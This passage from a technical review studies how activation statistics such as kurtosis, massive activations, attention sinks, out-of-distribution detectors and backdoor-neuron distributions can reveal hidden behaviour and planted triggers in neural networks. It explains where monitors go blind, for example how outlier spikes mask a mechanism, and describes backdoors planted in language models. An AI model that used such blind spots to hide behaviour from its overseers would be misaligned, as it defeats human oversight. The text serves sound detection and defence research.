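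They then compared the excess kurtosis of three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian, directions from sparse autoencoders had clearly heavier tails, and ICA directions had the heaviest. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its result mainly confirms that the algorithm worked. The sparse autoencoder result is more informative because nothing in the training rewards kurtosis.

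Noise seems unlikely to explain these heavy tails, although a search for non-Gaussian directions can find fake ones in pure noise. With GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and a million samples, a direction that points at a single noise vector has an excess kurtosis of about $768^2/10^6 \approx 0.6$. The four GPT-2 components that Liu and Han describe in most detail have an excess kurtosis of 23 to 298.

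The components also responded as expected to new text. Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components, 50 per model, and found a usable description for 142, with high confidence for 127. A second auditor then wrote sentences that should activate each of the 127 and similar ones that should not. The tests fully supported 121 of the descriptions and partly supported the other six. For example, one component responds to "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" with a score of −22.7, but the score is only 1.5 when "through" replaces "after". (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.)

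The component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298, compared with 31 for one for video-game discourse and 23 for one that detects a repeated section header. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs before it responds. In all three models, components that needed less text tended to have higher kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. An auditor who sorts directions by kurtosis will therefore see single words and stock phrases first. A hidden behaviour that depends on a broad condition, such as the general situation a conversation describes, would probably rank lower.

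Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The first measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from a few features. ICA was competitive with publicly available sparse autoencoders on this test and beat principal component analysis, which picks the directions of largest variance. The second test removes the features most associated with one concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts still work. ICA did better than the autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of features, but the autoencoders were competitive or better when it removed more. Liu and Han warn that the second test's results are sensitive to its settings.

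The comparison with principal components is the most relevant part for detection because it tests non-Gaussianity directly against variance. But the benchmark used common concepts with labelled examples, so it doesn't measure whether ICA can find something that happens once in a million inputs.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Researchers have known about the other source of heavy tails for longer, and first saw part of it in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens available to it and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how heads in BERT, a language model from 2018, put much of their weight on tokens with little content. Early layers favoured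 the marker that opens the input, middle layers the marker that separates sentences, and deep layers punctuation such as periods.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first finding activation coordinates with extremely large values, in GPT-2 in 2021. Dettmers and colleagues described "emergent outlier features" in the OPT and BLOOM models in 2022, according to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026). These outlier dimensions are large on nearly all tokens.

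Massive activations are a narrower category, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues defined in 2024 as values above 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median size of the entries in the same vector. They occur at a few fixed coordinates and only on certain tokens. The distinction matters for detection because a coordinate that is always large mostly shifts the mean, while one that is occasionally extremely large produces a heavy tail across inputs. Both can produce a heavy tail across the coordinates of one vector.

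### Where the spikes form

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write extreme values, or spikes, into the residual stream. Later blocks add values that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so a spike persists until a block near the end cancels it by adding an equally large value of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 creates the spike and block 62 cancels it.

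The blocks that create spikes are usually feed-forward blocks, which contain the model's neurons. For an affected coordinate $k$, the output is approximately

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the block's input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. If the input's component along $s$ doubles, the output quadruples. All affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$ and produce no spike.

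This mechanism is inactive on nearly all tokens and very strong on a few, which is almost exactly the pattern that a search for hidden behaviour assumes. Yet it occurs in ordinary models, and the trigger is mostly a token's position. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced a spike when they came first in the text, but rarely when they came later. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same linear operation to it in every text, and this pushes its vector towards $s$. Periods and newlines can reach the same direction in a similar way.

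Researchers don't agree on how general this account is. Shi and colleagues report that spikes emerge abruptly in a single layer across model families, for example in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. Chen, Tian and colleagues find such a jump in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but a gradual build-up in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use ordinary attention in only some layers and a substitute that takes less compute in the others. In these models, the spikes peak immediately before the ordinary attention layers and fade between them when those layers are far apart. A monitor may therefore record much larger outliers at one layer of such a model than at the next.

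### From spikes to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. In LLaMA and similar models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and giving it to a token that contributes nothing is harmless.

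Massive activations help to create such a token through normalisation. Before each block, Llama-style models rescale every vector to a standard length:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. If a few huge values make up most of the length, the division shrinks everything else to almost nothing. What remains is nearly the same vector for every spike token, whatever the text. An attention head can learn to recognise this constant vector and use it as a default.

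Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, measured how constant the spike is. After normalisation, the coordinates of the sink token in Llama 2 7B had a variance of about 0.0001 across inputs, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. The matrix that determines what an attention head copies from a token maps this vector to almost zero, so the sink passes on very little despite receiving a lot of attention. Replacing the vector with a precomputed average left the model's performance intact. This is good evidence that the spike serves an internal function rather than carrying information about the text, because the replacement would have removed that information and hurt performance.

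### What normalisation and the optimiser contribute

Spikes and sinks very often occur together. To test whether they are a single phenomenon, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, changing one setting at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how widespread sinks are across attention heads, and perplexity measures prediction error, so lower perplexity is better.

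| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Coordinate-by-coordinate squashing instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Longer memory in the optimiser (β₂ = 0.999) | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as much training data | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

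The baseline normalises the input of each block but not its output, so nothing limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. Also normalising the output cut the largest activation by a factor of seven and left the sinks almost unchanged. Sinks can therefore exist without massive activations, and removing massive activations need not reduce a model's accuracy.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, also matters. Caples and Neuhaus attribute the special role of individual coordinates to the optimiser Adam. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so unlike plain gradient descent, it depends on the choice of coordinate system. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they trained only with AdamW, a version of Adam. However, they found that AdamW's settings can alter the largest activation severalfold.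 Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, had the largest effect.

### How large the outliers are

Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 27 versions of openly available models on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens. The largest activations varied by nearly four orders of magnitude between models of comparable size. The table gives examples of these peaks, each from one representative layer, with the median size of the entries in the same vector.

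| Model | Largest activation | Median in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

Of the 24 models in the main analysis, 20 had massive activations by the 2024 definition. Model size was a poor predictor of peak activation. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B have similar numbers of parameters, but the peak is 23 times lower in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. Training time had no consistent effect. Ling-mini's peak rose from 7,648 to 10,240 between 5 and 20 trillion training tokens, while in the experiment by Sun and colleagues the peak fell when they doubled the data. A threshold for "abnormally large"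 activations in one model is therefore of little use for another model, or even for a later version of the same one.

### What this does to a monitor

One such value can dominate both a vector's length and its cosine similarity with other vectors. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian and one of them is set to 1,000, that coordinate supplies about 99.6% of the squared length. Two otherwise unrelated vectors with this spike in the same coordinate have a cosine similarity of about 0.996, compared with close to 0 without it.

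Kurtosis across coordinates is about 4,060, close to the maximum of 4,094 for a vector of this length. If a hidden mechanism then activates with a strength of 8 along an ordinary direction, the kurtosis *falls* by about 0.5, because the other coordinates get slightly larger. This change is smaller than the random variation between such vectors.

Kurtosis across inputs has a similar problem. If the spike occurs on the first token of every 1,000-token text, the mixture formulas with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\mu = 1{,}000$ give the coordinate an excess kurtosis of about 990. A mechanism with $\mu = 8$ has an excess kurtosis of at most 14.6, whatever its frequency, so the spike would rank far above it in a list of directions sorted by kurtosis.

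Spikes also distort covariances. In the same example, the spike coordinate has a variance of 1,000, about a fifth of the total over all 4,096 coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance partly corrects for this by dividing by the standard deviation, which reduces the spike from 1,000 to about 32. But the squared distance of every first token is still about 11 standard deviations above that of a typical token. A monitor that scores each text by its most unusual token would therefore nearly always pick the first token.

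Coordinates that are large on every token cause a different problem. They leave kurtosis across inputs alone, because subtracting the mean removes a constant, but they can disable a sparse autoencoder. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the input to one of the autoencoder's features, which has weights $w$:

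$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Only the second term depends on the input. If the mean $\mu$ is very large, the first term determines whether a feature activates, so features that point away from the mean never activate and features that point towards it activate on every input.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. They derive that the share of features that start out permanently negative is about $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. This share is around 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$, which is roughly the value in the protein model AlphaFold3. At $\gamma = 15$, many more features die because others always outcompete them. Across 454 combinations of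 models and layers, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features at the start of training was 0.82 or 0.89, depending on how the features die.

This is less worrying for audits of language models than it sounds, because Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead features on every language model they tested. The worst cases were protein and vision models. An auditor who relies on an autoencoder should still check $\gamma$, since an auditor can't learn anything from a dead feature.

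### Remedies and what they discard

Subtracting the mean is the easiest and least risky remedy. In AlphaFold3, it reduced dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts an average activation before comparing vectors by cosine similarity, to reduce the part that all activations share. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset but not spikes on particular tokens.

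Row normalisation, which scales each vector to length one, stops a few long vectors from dominating a fit. It also discards length, so it would hide a mechanism that mainly made vectors longer. The spike still dominates its vector after normalisation. In the 4,096-coordinate example, a typical entry shrinks to 0.016 in an ordinary vector but to 0.001 in one with a spike, so normalisation scales down the content of spike tokens 16 times more than that of other tokens.

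Whitening puts every direction on the same scale. This hardly affects a rare mechanism in an ordinary direction, because the mechanism adds little to the variance, but it hides anything that shares a coordinate with a spike. If the spike gives the coordinate a standard deviation of 32, a hidden mechanism that moves it by 8 on another token moves it by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Estimating the mean and covariance without the spike tokens avoids this. Whitening also magnifies directions with very little variance, where the estimates are least reliable.

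A defender can also leave the outlier coordinates out of the monitor's copy of the activations. This doesn't change the model, but the monitor then ignores coordinates with a large influence on the output. When Su, Sun and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates at the input of each ordinary attention layer inside running models, average accuracy fell by 22% to 64%. This is compatible with the finding that a constant can replace the whole vector. Accuracy depends on the spike being present, but doesn't seem to depend on it varying. These results don't show whether an attacker could make it vary in a useful way.

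Engineers rotate the coordinate system to make models easier to compress. The rotation spreads a spike over all coordinates, which lowers kurtosis across coordinates. It does not change lengths, cosines or Mahalanobis distances, so it does not help monitors that use them.

Spike tokens are easy to leave out because they are mostly first tokens and delimiters, but a detector would then miss any disturbance at those known positions. Comparing them with their own reference data seems better. Their normalised vectors vary so little that even a small disturbance should stand out. This is a conjecture, because Chen, Lee and colleagues measured this constancy to compress models, not to detect attacks.

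### Do hidden behaviours use the outliers?

The evidence on this is indirect. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Forgetting to Forget* that hidden triggers that restore supposedly unlearned knowledge work best at attention sinks. This finding is about positions in the text, not the outlier coordinates, but it is a good reason to keep monitoring the first tokens.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines another backdoor, which appears to work outside the outlier coordinates. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers gather information about the trigger at the last token of the input. The signal then travels in directions that the model doesn't normally use to represent which language it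 is processing. The analysis didn't test whether outlier coordinates were involved, but nothing in it suggests that the backdoor needs them.

The clearest link between extreme activations and a malfunction comes from an accidental failure that can occur in models such as LLaMA-2 when a text repeats the same word many times. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the vectors of the repeated word grow longer with each repetition, until they resemble the vector of the first token. The sink mechanism then handles them as if they were first tokens. A monitor that tracked the length of vectors after the first token could plausibly detect this.

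Only some failures involving repeated words come with abnormal attention sinks. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compares a case in which models miscount a repeated word in a list with one in which they don't fail. In all five Llama and Qwen models, attention was spread over the list almost equally in both cases, which rules out sinks as the explanation for the miscounting.

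### Telling selectivity from bookkeeping

An investigator who finds a heavy tail can change the input to check whether it comes from a bookkeeping spike or a selective feature. If the extreme value stays when a different word comes first and disappears when the original word moves further back, it depends on position. If it follows a word, phrase or topic to new positions and disappears when the wording changes, it is selective. Bookkeeping spikes also involve the same few coordinates in nearly fixed proportions. Replacing the normalised vector with its average should leave the model's output almost unchanged for a bookkeeping spike, but for a selective feature it should change the output on the texts that activate it, provided the model uses the feature.

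Such tests can rule out bookkeeping, but they can't establish that a selective feature is dangerous. Liu and Han describe a component for cryptography and computer security in Gemma 2 2B, and another for language about following or violating rules in Qwen 3.5 2B. Either label would concern an auditor, but both components respond to ordinary text on those subjects. A detector for a planted trigger could be just as selective and have a similar kurtosis. The difference is in what the model does once the feature is active, which can't be determined from the distribution of the feature's values.

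## Do unfamiliar inputs produce differently shaped activations?

Pictures of unfamiliar things often change the distribution of activations in an image classifier, and researchers have used these changes to detect such pictures since at least 2016. Several of their methods use information about the distribution beyond its mean and covariance, but most of the detectors that currently rank highest don't.

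*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding test samples that belong to none of the training categories. A classifier with 1,000 categories assigns one of them to any picture, often with high confidence even when none fits. The usual measure of a detector is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Most papers call this the false positive rate because they count familiar images as positives, but "miss rate" is clearer because these are unfamiliar images that the detector fails to flag. A detector that flagged images at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

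### The second-order baseline

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis detector for image classifiers in 2018. In its common form, it takes the activation vector $h(x)$ from the last layer before the class scores and finds the squared distance to the nearest class centre:

$$s(x) = \min_c\ (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training vectors around their class means, pooled over all classes. Because each class has its own centre, the detector can accept a typical dog and a typical lorry but flag something halfway between them. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the detector in effect models every class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. If the shape of the distribution contains useful extra information, a method that uses higher moments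 should be able to beat this detector.

OpenMax (Bendale and Boult, 2016) was an early attempt to model a tail explicitly. It measures how far an image's class scores are from the average for a class, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances among correctly classified training images. The use of a Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. OpenMax models the tail of the distances from a mean, rather than the tail of the activations themselves. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compares many detectors under the same conditions, reports an AUROC of 0.893 for OpenMax on images very different from those in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Using the classifier's confidence alone gives 0.852. On images closer to ImageNet's, OpenMax is slightly worse than confidence,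 at 0.748 against 0.760.

### ReAct and positive skewness

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) studied the last layer before the class scores in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They averaged each unit's activation over many images. For ImageNet pictures, the averages were nearly the same for all units. For photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, the averages varied much more, and a few were very high. Their distribution was clearly positively skewed, and three other sets of unfamiliar images gave the same result.

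This is skewness across units, calculated from averages over a whole dataset, so it describes a collection of images and not a single one. ReAct never calculates it when scoring an image. It cuts off every activation above a limit $c$,

$$\bar z = \min(z, c)$$

and computes the class scores from the clipped values. The detector then uses the energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$. A low value marks an image as unfamiliar.

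Suppose four units feed into one class, each with a weight of 2, and the clipping limit is 1. A familiar image produces activations of 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and an unfamiliar one produces 0.1, 3.4, 0 and 0.2. Before clipping, the class scores are 7.0 for the familiar image and 7.4 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image appears slightly more familiar. After clipping, the scores are 6.6 and 2.6. If the other classes score much lower, the energy scores are close to these values, and the two images are easy to separate.

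To explain the effect, Sun and colleagues model familiar activations as a Gaussian with its negative values replaced by zero. For unfamiliar ones they use an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, which joins two half-Gaussians at a peak $\mu$. The left half has width $\sigma(1+\epsilon)$ and the right half $\sigma(1-\epsilon)$, so a negative $\epsilon$ gives a longer right tail. The average amount that clipping removes is

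$$\mathbb{E}[z-\bar z] = (1-\epsilon)^2\sigma\,\big[\phi(k) - k\,(1-\Phi(k))\big], \qquad k = \frac{c-\mu}{(1-\epsilon)\sigma}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. With $\mu = 0.5$, $c = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, clipping removes 0.042 from a symmetric distribution and 0.137 from one with $\epsilon = -0.4$.

Stretching the right half raises the mean and the variance as well as the skewness. A symmetric Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the skewed distribution would lose 0.129, so in this example the mean and variance account for about nine tenths of the extra reduction. A symmetric distribution with $\sigma = 1$ loses even more, 0.198.

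Averaged over the four sets of unfamiliar images, clipping reduced the energy score's miss rate from 58.4% to 31.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison missed 56.5%, and the Mahalanobis detector missed 87.4%. Sun and colleagues used images of random noise to choose the clipping limit, which they set at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images. The miss rate depended heavily on this limit, rising to 44.6% with the 99th percentile and 74.6% with the 65th. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, clipping reduced the miss rate only from 35.6% to 32.9%.

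Sun and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation causes the irregular activations. This operation rescales each activation using a mean and variance from the training data, which are wrong for unfamiliar images. When they recomputed both from a batch of unfamiliar images, the irregular pattern disappeared, and the AUROC on iNaturalist reached 0.996, compared with 0.962 for ReAct. So the skewness may be a by-product of mismatched means and variances. But batch normalisation can't be the full explanation, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations on unfamiliar images, and ReAct helped in those networks too.

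### Higher-order Gram matrices

A convolutional network applies each of its filters at every position in an image, which gives a grid of activations called a channel. If $F$ is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix $FF^\top$ contains the sum of products for every pair of channels. It is large where two channels are active in the same places. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, generalised it by raising every activation to a power $p$ first:

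$$G^p = \left(F^p\,(F^p)^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

All powers here apply to individual entries, and the method uses every $p$ from 1 to 10. The ordinary Gram matrix, $p = 1$, is a second-order statistic. At $p = 2$ the diagonal contains sums of fourth powers, which kurtosis is also based on, and at $p = 10$ it contains sums of twentieth powers. These sums are neither centred nor standardised, so they respond to changes in scale as well as shape.

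High powers emphasise the tail because the largest activation increasingly dominates the sum as $p$ rises. For example, a channel might have 49 positions, with an activation of 0.5 at 48 of them and 3 at the other. At $p = 1$ the diagonal entry is 48 × 0.25 + 9 = 21, and the peak contributes 43% of it. At $p = 4$ the peak contributes more than 99.99% of the sum, and the entry is almost exactly $3^2 = 9$. Sastry and Oore introduced the higher powers after noticing that many tiny activations could add up to a normal-looking value and hide an anomaly.

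The detector then works as follows.

1. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
2. For a new image, look up the ranges for its predicted class. An entry inside its range counts as zero. An entry outside counts as its relative distance from the nearer end, so a value of 15 against a range of 2 to 10 counts as 0.5.
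3. Add up the deviations in each layer, divide by that layer's average deviation on held-out familiar images, and sum over layers.

In practice they used the matrix's row sums instead of its individual entries, which made little difference to the results.

The Gram detector needs no examples of unfamiliar images, whereas the 2018 version of the Mahalanobis detector used some to tune its settings. Even so, the Gram detector had the best result in 15 of 24 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar set. Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019), in *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran both detectors on the same type of network and got closer results, with the Gram detector having the lower miss rate in five of nine pairings. When the familiar data were CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the unfamiliar data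 were room scenes, the Gram detector's miss rate was 3.0% and the Mahalanobis detector's was 9.1%. When the familiar data were photographs of house numbers and the unfamiliar data were CIFAR-10, the Gram detector's miss rate was 14.3% and the Mahalanobis detector's was 1.6%.

The Gram detector did badly when the two datasets were similar. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it missed 67.1% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 58.4% for Mahalanobis and 66.7% for plain confidence. With the datasets swapped, it missed about 88%. One likely reason is that Gram matrices, which style-transfer software also uses, mostly capture texture and style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different subjects but much the same style. Sastry and Oore also found that early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns, were the most informative.

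### Comparing whole distributions

One can also compare entire distributions instead of choosing moments. *HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) takes a layer's weights $W_{ij}$ and inputs $x_j$, and makes a histogram of the absolute products $|W_{ij}x_j|$ for each image. It compares this with an average histogram for the predicted class using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two lists of equal length, one can sort both and average the absolute differences between corresponding values. A neuron that outputs 0 nine times and 10 once has the same mean and variance as one that outputs −2 five times and 4 five times, but the Wasserstein distance between their output distributions is 3.2.

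A histogram does discard which connection produced which value. Two images that activate entirely different neurons could have the same histogram.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report an average miss rate of 0.03% for ResNet-50 on the four datasets from the ReAct experiments, compared with 20.7% for the next best method. This number warrants caution. Their histograms leave out values below a cutoff, and they tuned that cutoff for accuracy on the same datasets they report. With no cutoff in the convolutional layer, the miss rate was 23.3%. Tuning alone doesn't explain the result, because every positive cutoff they tried in that layer gave 0.03%. But the method did far worse on a harder test, in which a small network learned eight of the CIFAR-10 classes and the other two were unfamiliar. Its miss rate there was 82% with the final layer alone and 24% at best with two layers.

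Later benchmarks make the figure look stranger. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors, not including HAct, on several networks and datasets. For each dataset, the table compares the HAct result with the best result from those 21 detectors on ResNet-50.

| Unfamiliar images | Best of 21 detectors | HAct |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 0.02% |
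| Textures | 33.7% | 0.07% |
| Places | 64.9% | 0.02% |

The Places result is especially odd. An earlier team had checked 400 images from this dataset by hand and removed the 247 that contained an object from an ImageNet class. A detector of unfamiliar objects should accept many of those 247, yet HAct flagged 99.98% of the whole dataset. Photographs of scenes may produce different histograms even when they contain familiar objects. Or the histograms may reflect how the files were collected or processed, and Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that detectors can exploit such differences between datasets.

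### How the methods rank now

The Gram detector did much worse in the OpenOOD tests than in its original evaluation. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for very different images was 0.717, compared with the 0.991 or higher that Sastry and Oore reported on all four of their main test sets. The two evaluations used different networks and some different datasets, but it isn't clear which difference matters. The next table gives AUROCs for a smaller ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes. "Near" images resemble the training classes and "far" images don't. The Mahalanobis figures come from *RankOOD* (2025), which reproduces the same benchmark.

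| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| OpenMax | 0.803 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.819 | 0.923 |
| Gram matrices | 0.677 | 0.712 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.619 | 0.747 |

The ranking of detectors can also reverse completely. On the dataset in *ICONIC-444* (2026), the Gram detector missed 14.0% of unfamiliar images on average, against 32.0% for OpenMax and 51.7% for ReAct. These reversals are a good reason to doubt the common assumption that a detector that does well on one benchmark will do well on others, which *SABRE* (2026), a system for choosing between detectors, also questions.

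Mahalanobis looks weak in the table above, but Müller and Hein found a simple way to improve it. They noticed that its accuracy varied greatly between equally good classifiers, and traced this to heavy tails in the activations of familiar images. In the SwinV2-B network, the lengths of the activation vectors varied much more than a Gaussian model would predict, both within and between classes. Images with short vectors got low distances whether they were familiar or not. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them as familiar. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case, because they activate the network so little.

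The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every vector to length one before estimating the means and covariance. This brought the activations closer to a Gaussian and made the classes' covariances more similar. On NINCO, a dataset that contains no objects from ImageNet classes, the miss rate for SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Scaling helped in 41 of 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe that already produced vector lengths close to what a Gaussian model predicts.

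The table below shows average miss rates over those 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, followed by results for two networks on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues built that benchmark from 655 mislabelled pictures in ImageNet, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled "electric ray". Since the familiar and unfamiliar pictures all come from ImageNet, a detector can't tell them apart by source.

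| Detector | 44 networks | Fi-ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.7% | 85.8% | 70.5% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 88.9% | 67.2% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% | 96.9% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 91.0% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 82.3% | 65.0% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, it or a close relative had the lowest miss rate on six of eight networks. ReAct's advantage over plain energy has shrunk to two points on average, and it fails outright on some networks. Müller and Hein measured a 99.4% miss rate for ReAct on a more accurate version of ResNet-50, the design on which it had first succeeded. Fine distinctions remain very hard. The best combination of classifier and detector missed 64.4% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Models that match pictures with text did better when they also had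 a list of plausible unfamiliar categories, but the best of them still missed 51%.

### What the higher orders add

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, so they can't isolate the contribution of higher moments. The Gram experiments come closest, because Sastry and Oore built detectors from one power at a time and kept the rest of the method the same. Higher powers improved detection over the ordinary Gram matrix in 24 of 28 cases, and most of the gain was reached by the fourth power. This is evidence that the tails of activations contain information about unfamiliarity that second-order products don't capture. But when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar data, higher powers made detection worse on both networks.

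The baseline in that experiment was also weaker than it could have been. Sastry and Oore mention a detector by Quintanilha and colleagues that uses only channel means and standard deviations and achieved results comparable to the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, though it needed examples of unfamiliar images for training. For HAct, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi didn't compare their histograms with the mean and variance of the same values.

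Mahalanobis++ suggests a more modest use for higher-order statistics: checking the reference data for heavy tails. These are a warning sign that a covariance-based detector will work badly unless its inputs are rescaled first. An engineer can run this check with familiar images alone. It doesn't show whether a particular new image is unfamiliar, but it may improve accuracy more than adding skewness or kurtosis to the score.

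### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar computation

All of these benchmarks contain unfamiliar subjects, whereas a monitor for hidden behaviour has to detect ordinary-looking inputs that set off an unusual computation. A photograph of a new fish species is unfamiliar, but the classifier may process it much like any other fish. A backdoor's trigger may be a small patch on an otherwise normal picture. If the attacker planted the backdoor through the training data, the network has already learned from many pictures with that patch, so it may respond to them without the erratic activations that ReAct relies on.

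Comparing activations with those of the *predicted* class seems more promising. Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The early layers probably still respond to the stop sign's shape and lettering, so some of their Gram entries may fall outside the range for speed limit signs, even though the picture is familiar. Beatrix, a later detector, uses Gram matrices in this way to detect backdoors. The Mahalanobis detector could make the same check by measuring the distance to the predicted class only. Its usual score uses the nearest class centre, so it would accept an image with activations typical of a stop sign, whatever label the classifier gave it. Language models have no such fixed list of classes, so a monitor that uses Mahalanobis distances on them needs another way to choose the reference data for each input.

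## Do backdoors in image classifiers change the distribution of activations?

Backdoors change the distribution of activations in most of the image classifiers that researchers have tested, and sometimes the change is concentrated in two or three neurons. Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add a trigger to some of the images, typically relabel those images as a target class, and let the victim train a network on the result. The trained network classifies normal images correctly but assigns nearly every image with the trigger to the target class.

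### Two populations in one neuron

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested the idea most directly, by running 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a trigger and 1,000 without through an infected network. They treated each channel of the convolutional network as a neuron and the largest value in the channel's grid as its pre-activation. They called a neuron a "backdoor neuron" if removing it weakened the backdoor by more than a set amount. The pre-activations for the two sets of images formed two separate humps in a typical backdoor neuron, but had nearly the same distribution in a typical benign one.

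Zheng and colleagues therefore model the pre-activation of neuron $k$ over the poisoned training set as a mixture of two Gaussians:

$$\phi_k \sim (1-\rho)\,N(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2) + \rho\,N(\hat\mu_k, \hat\sigma_k^2)$$

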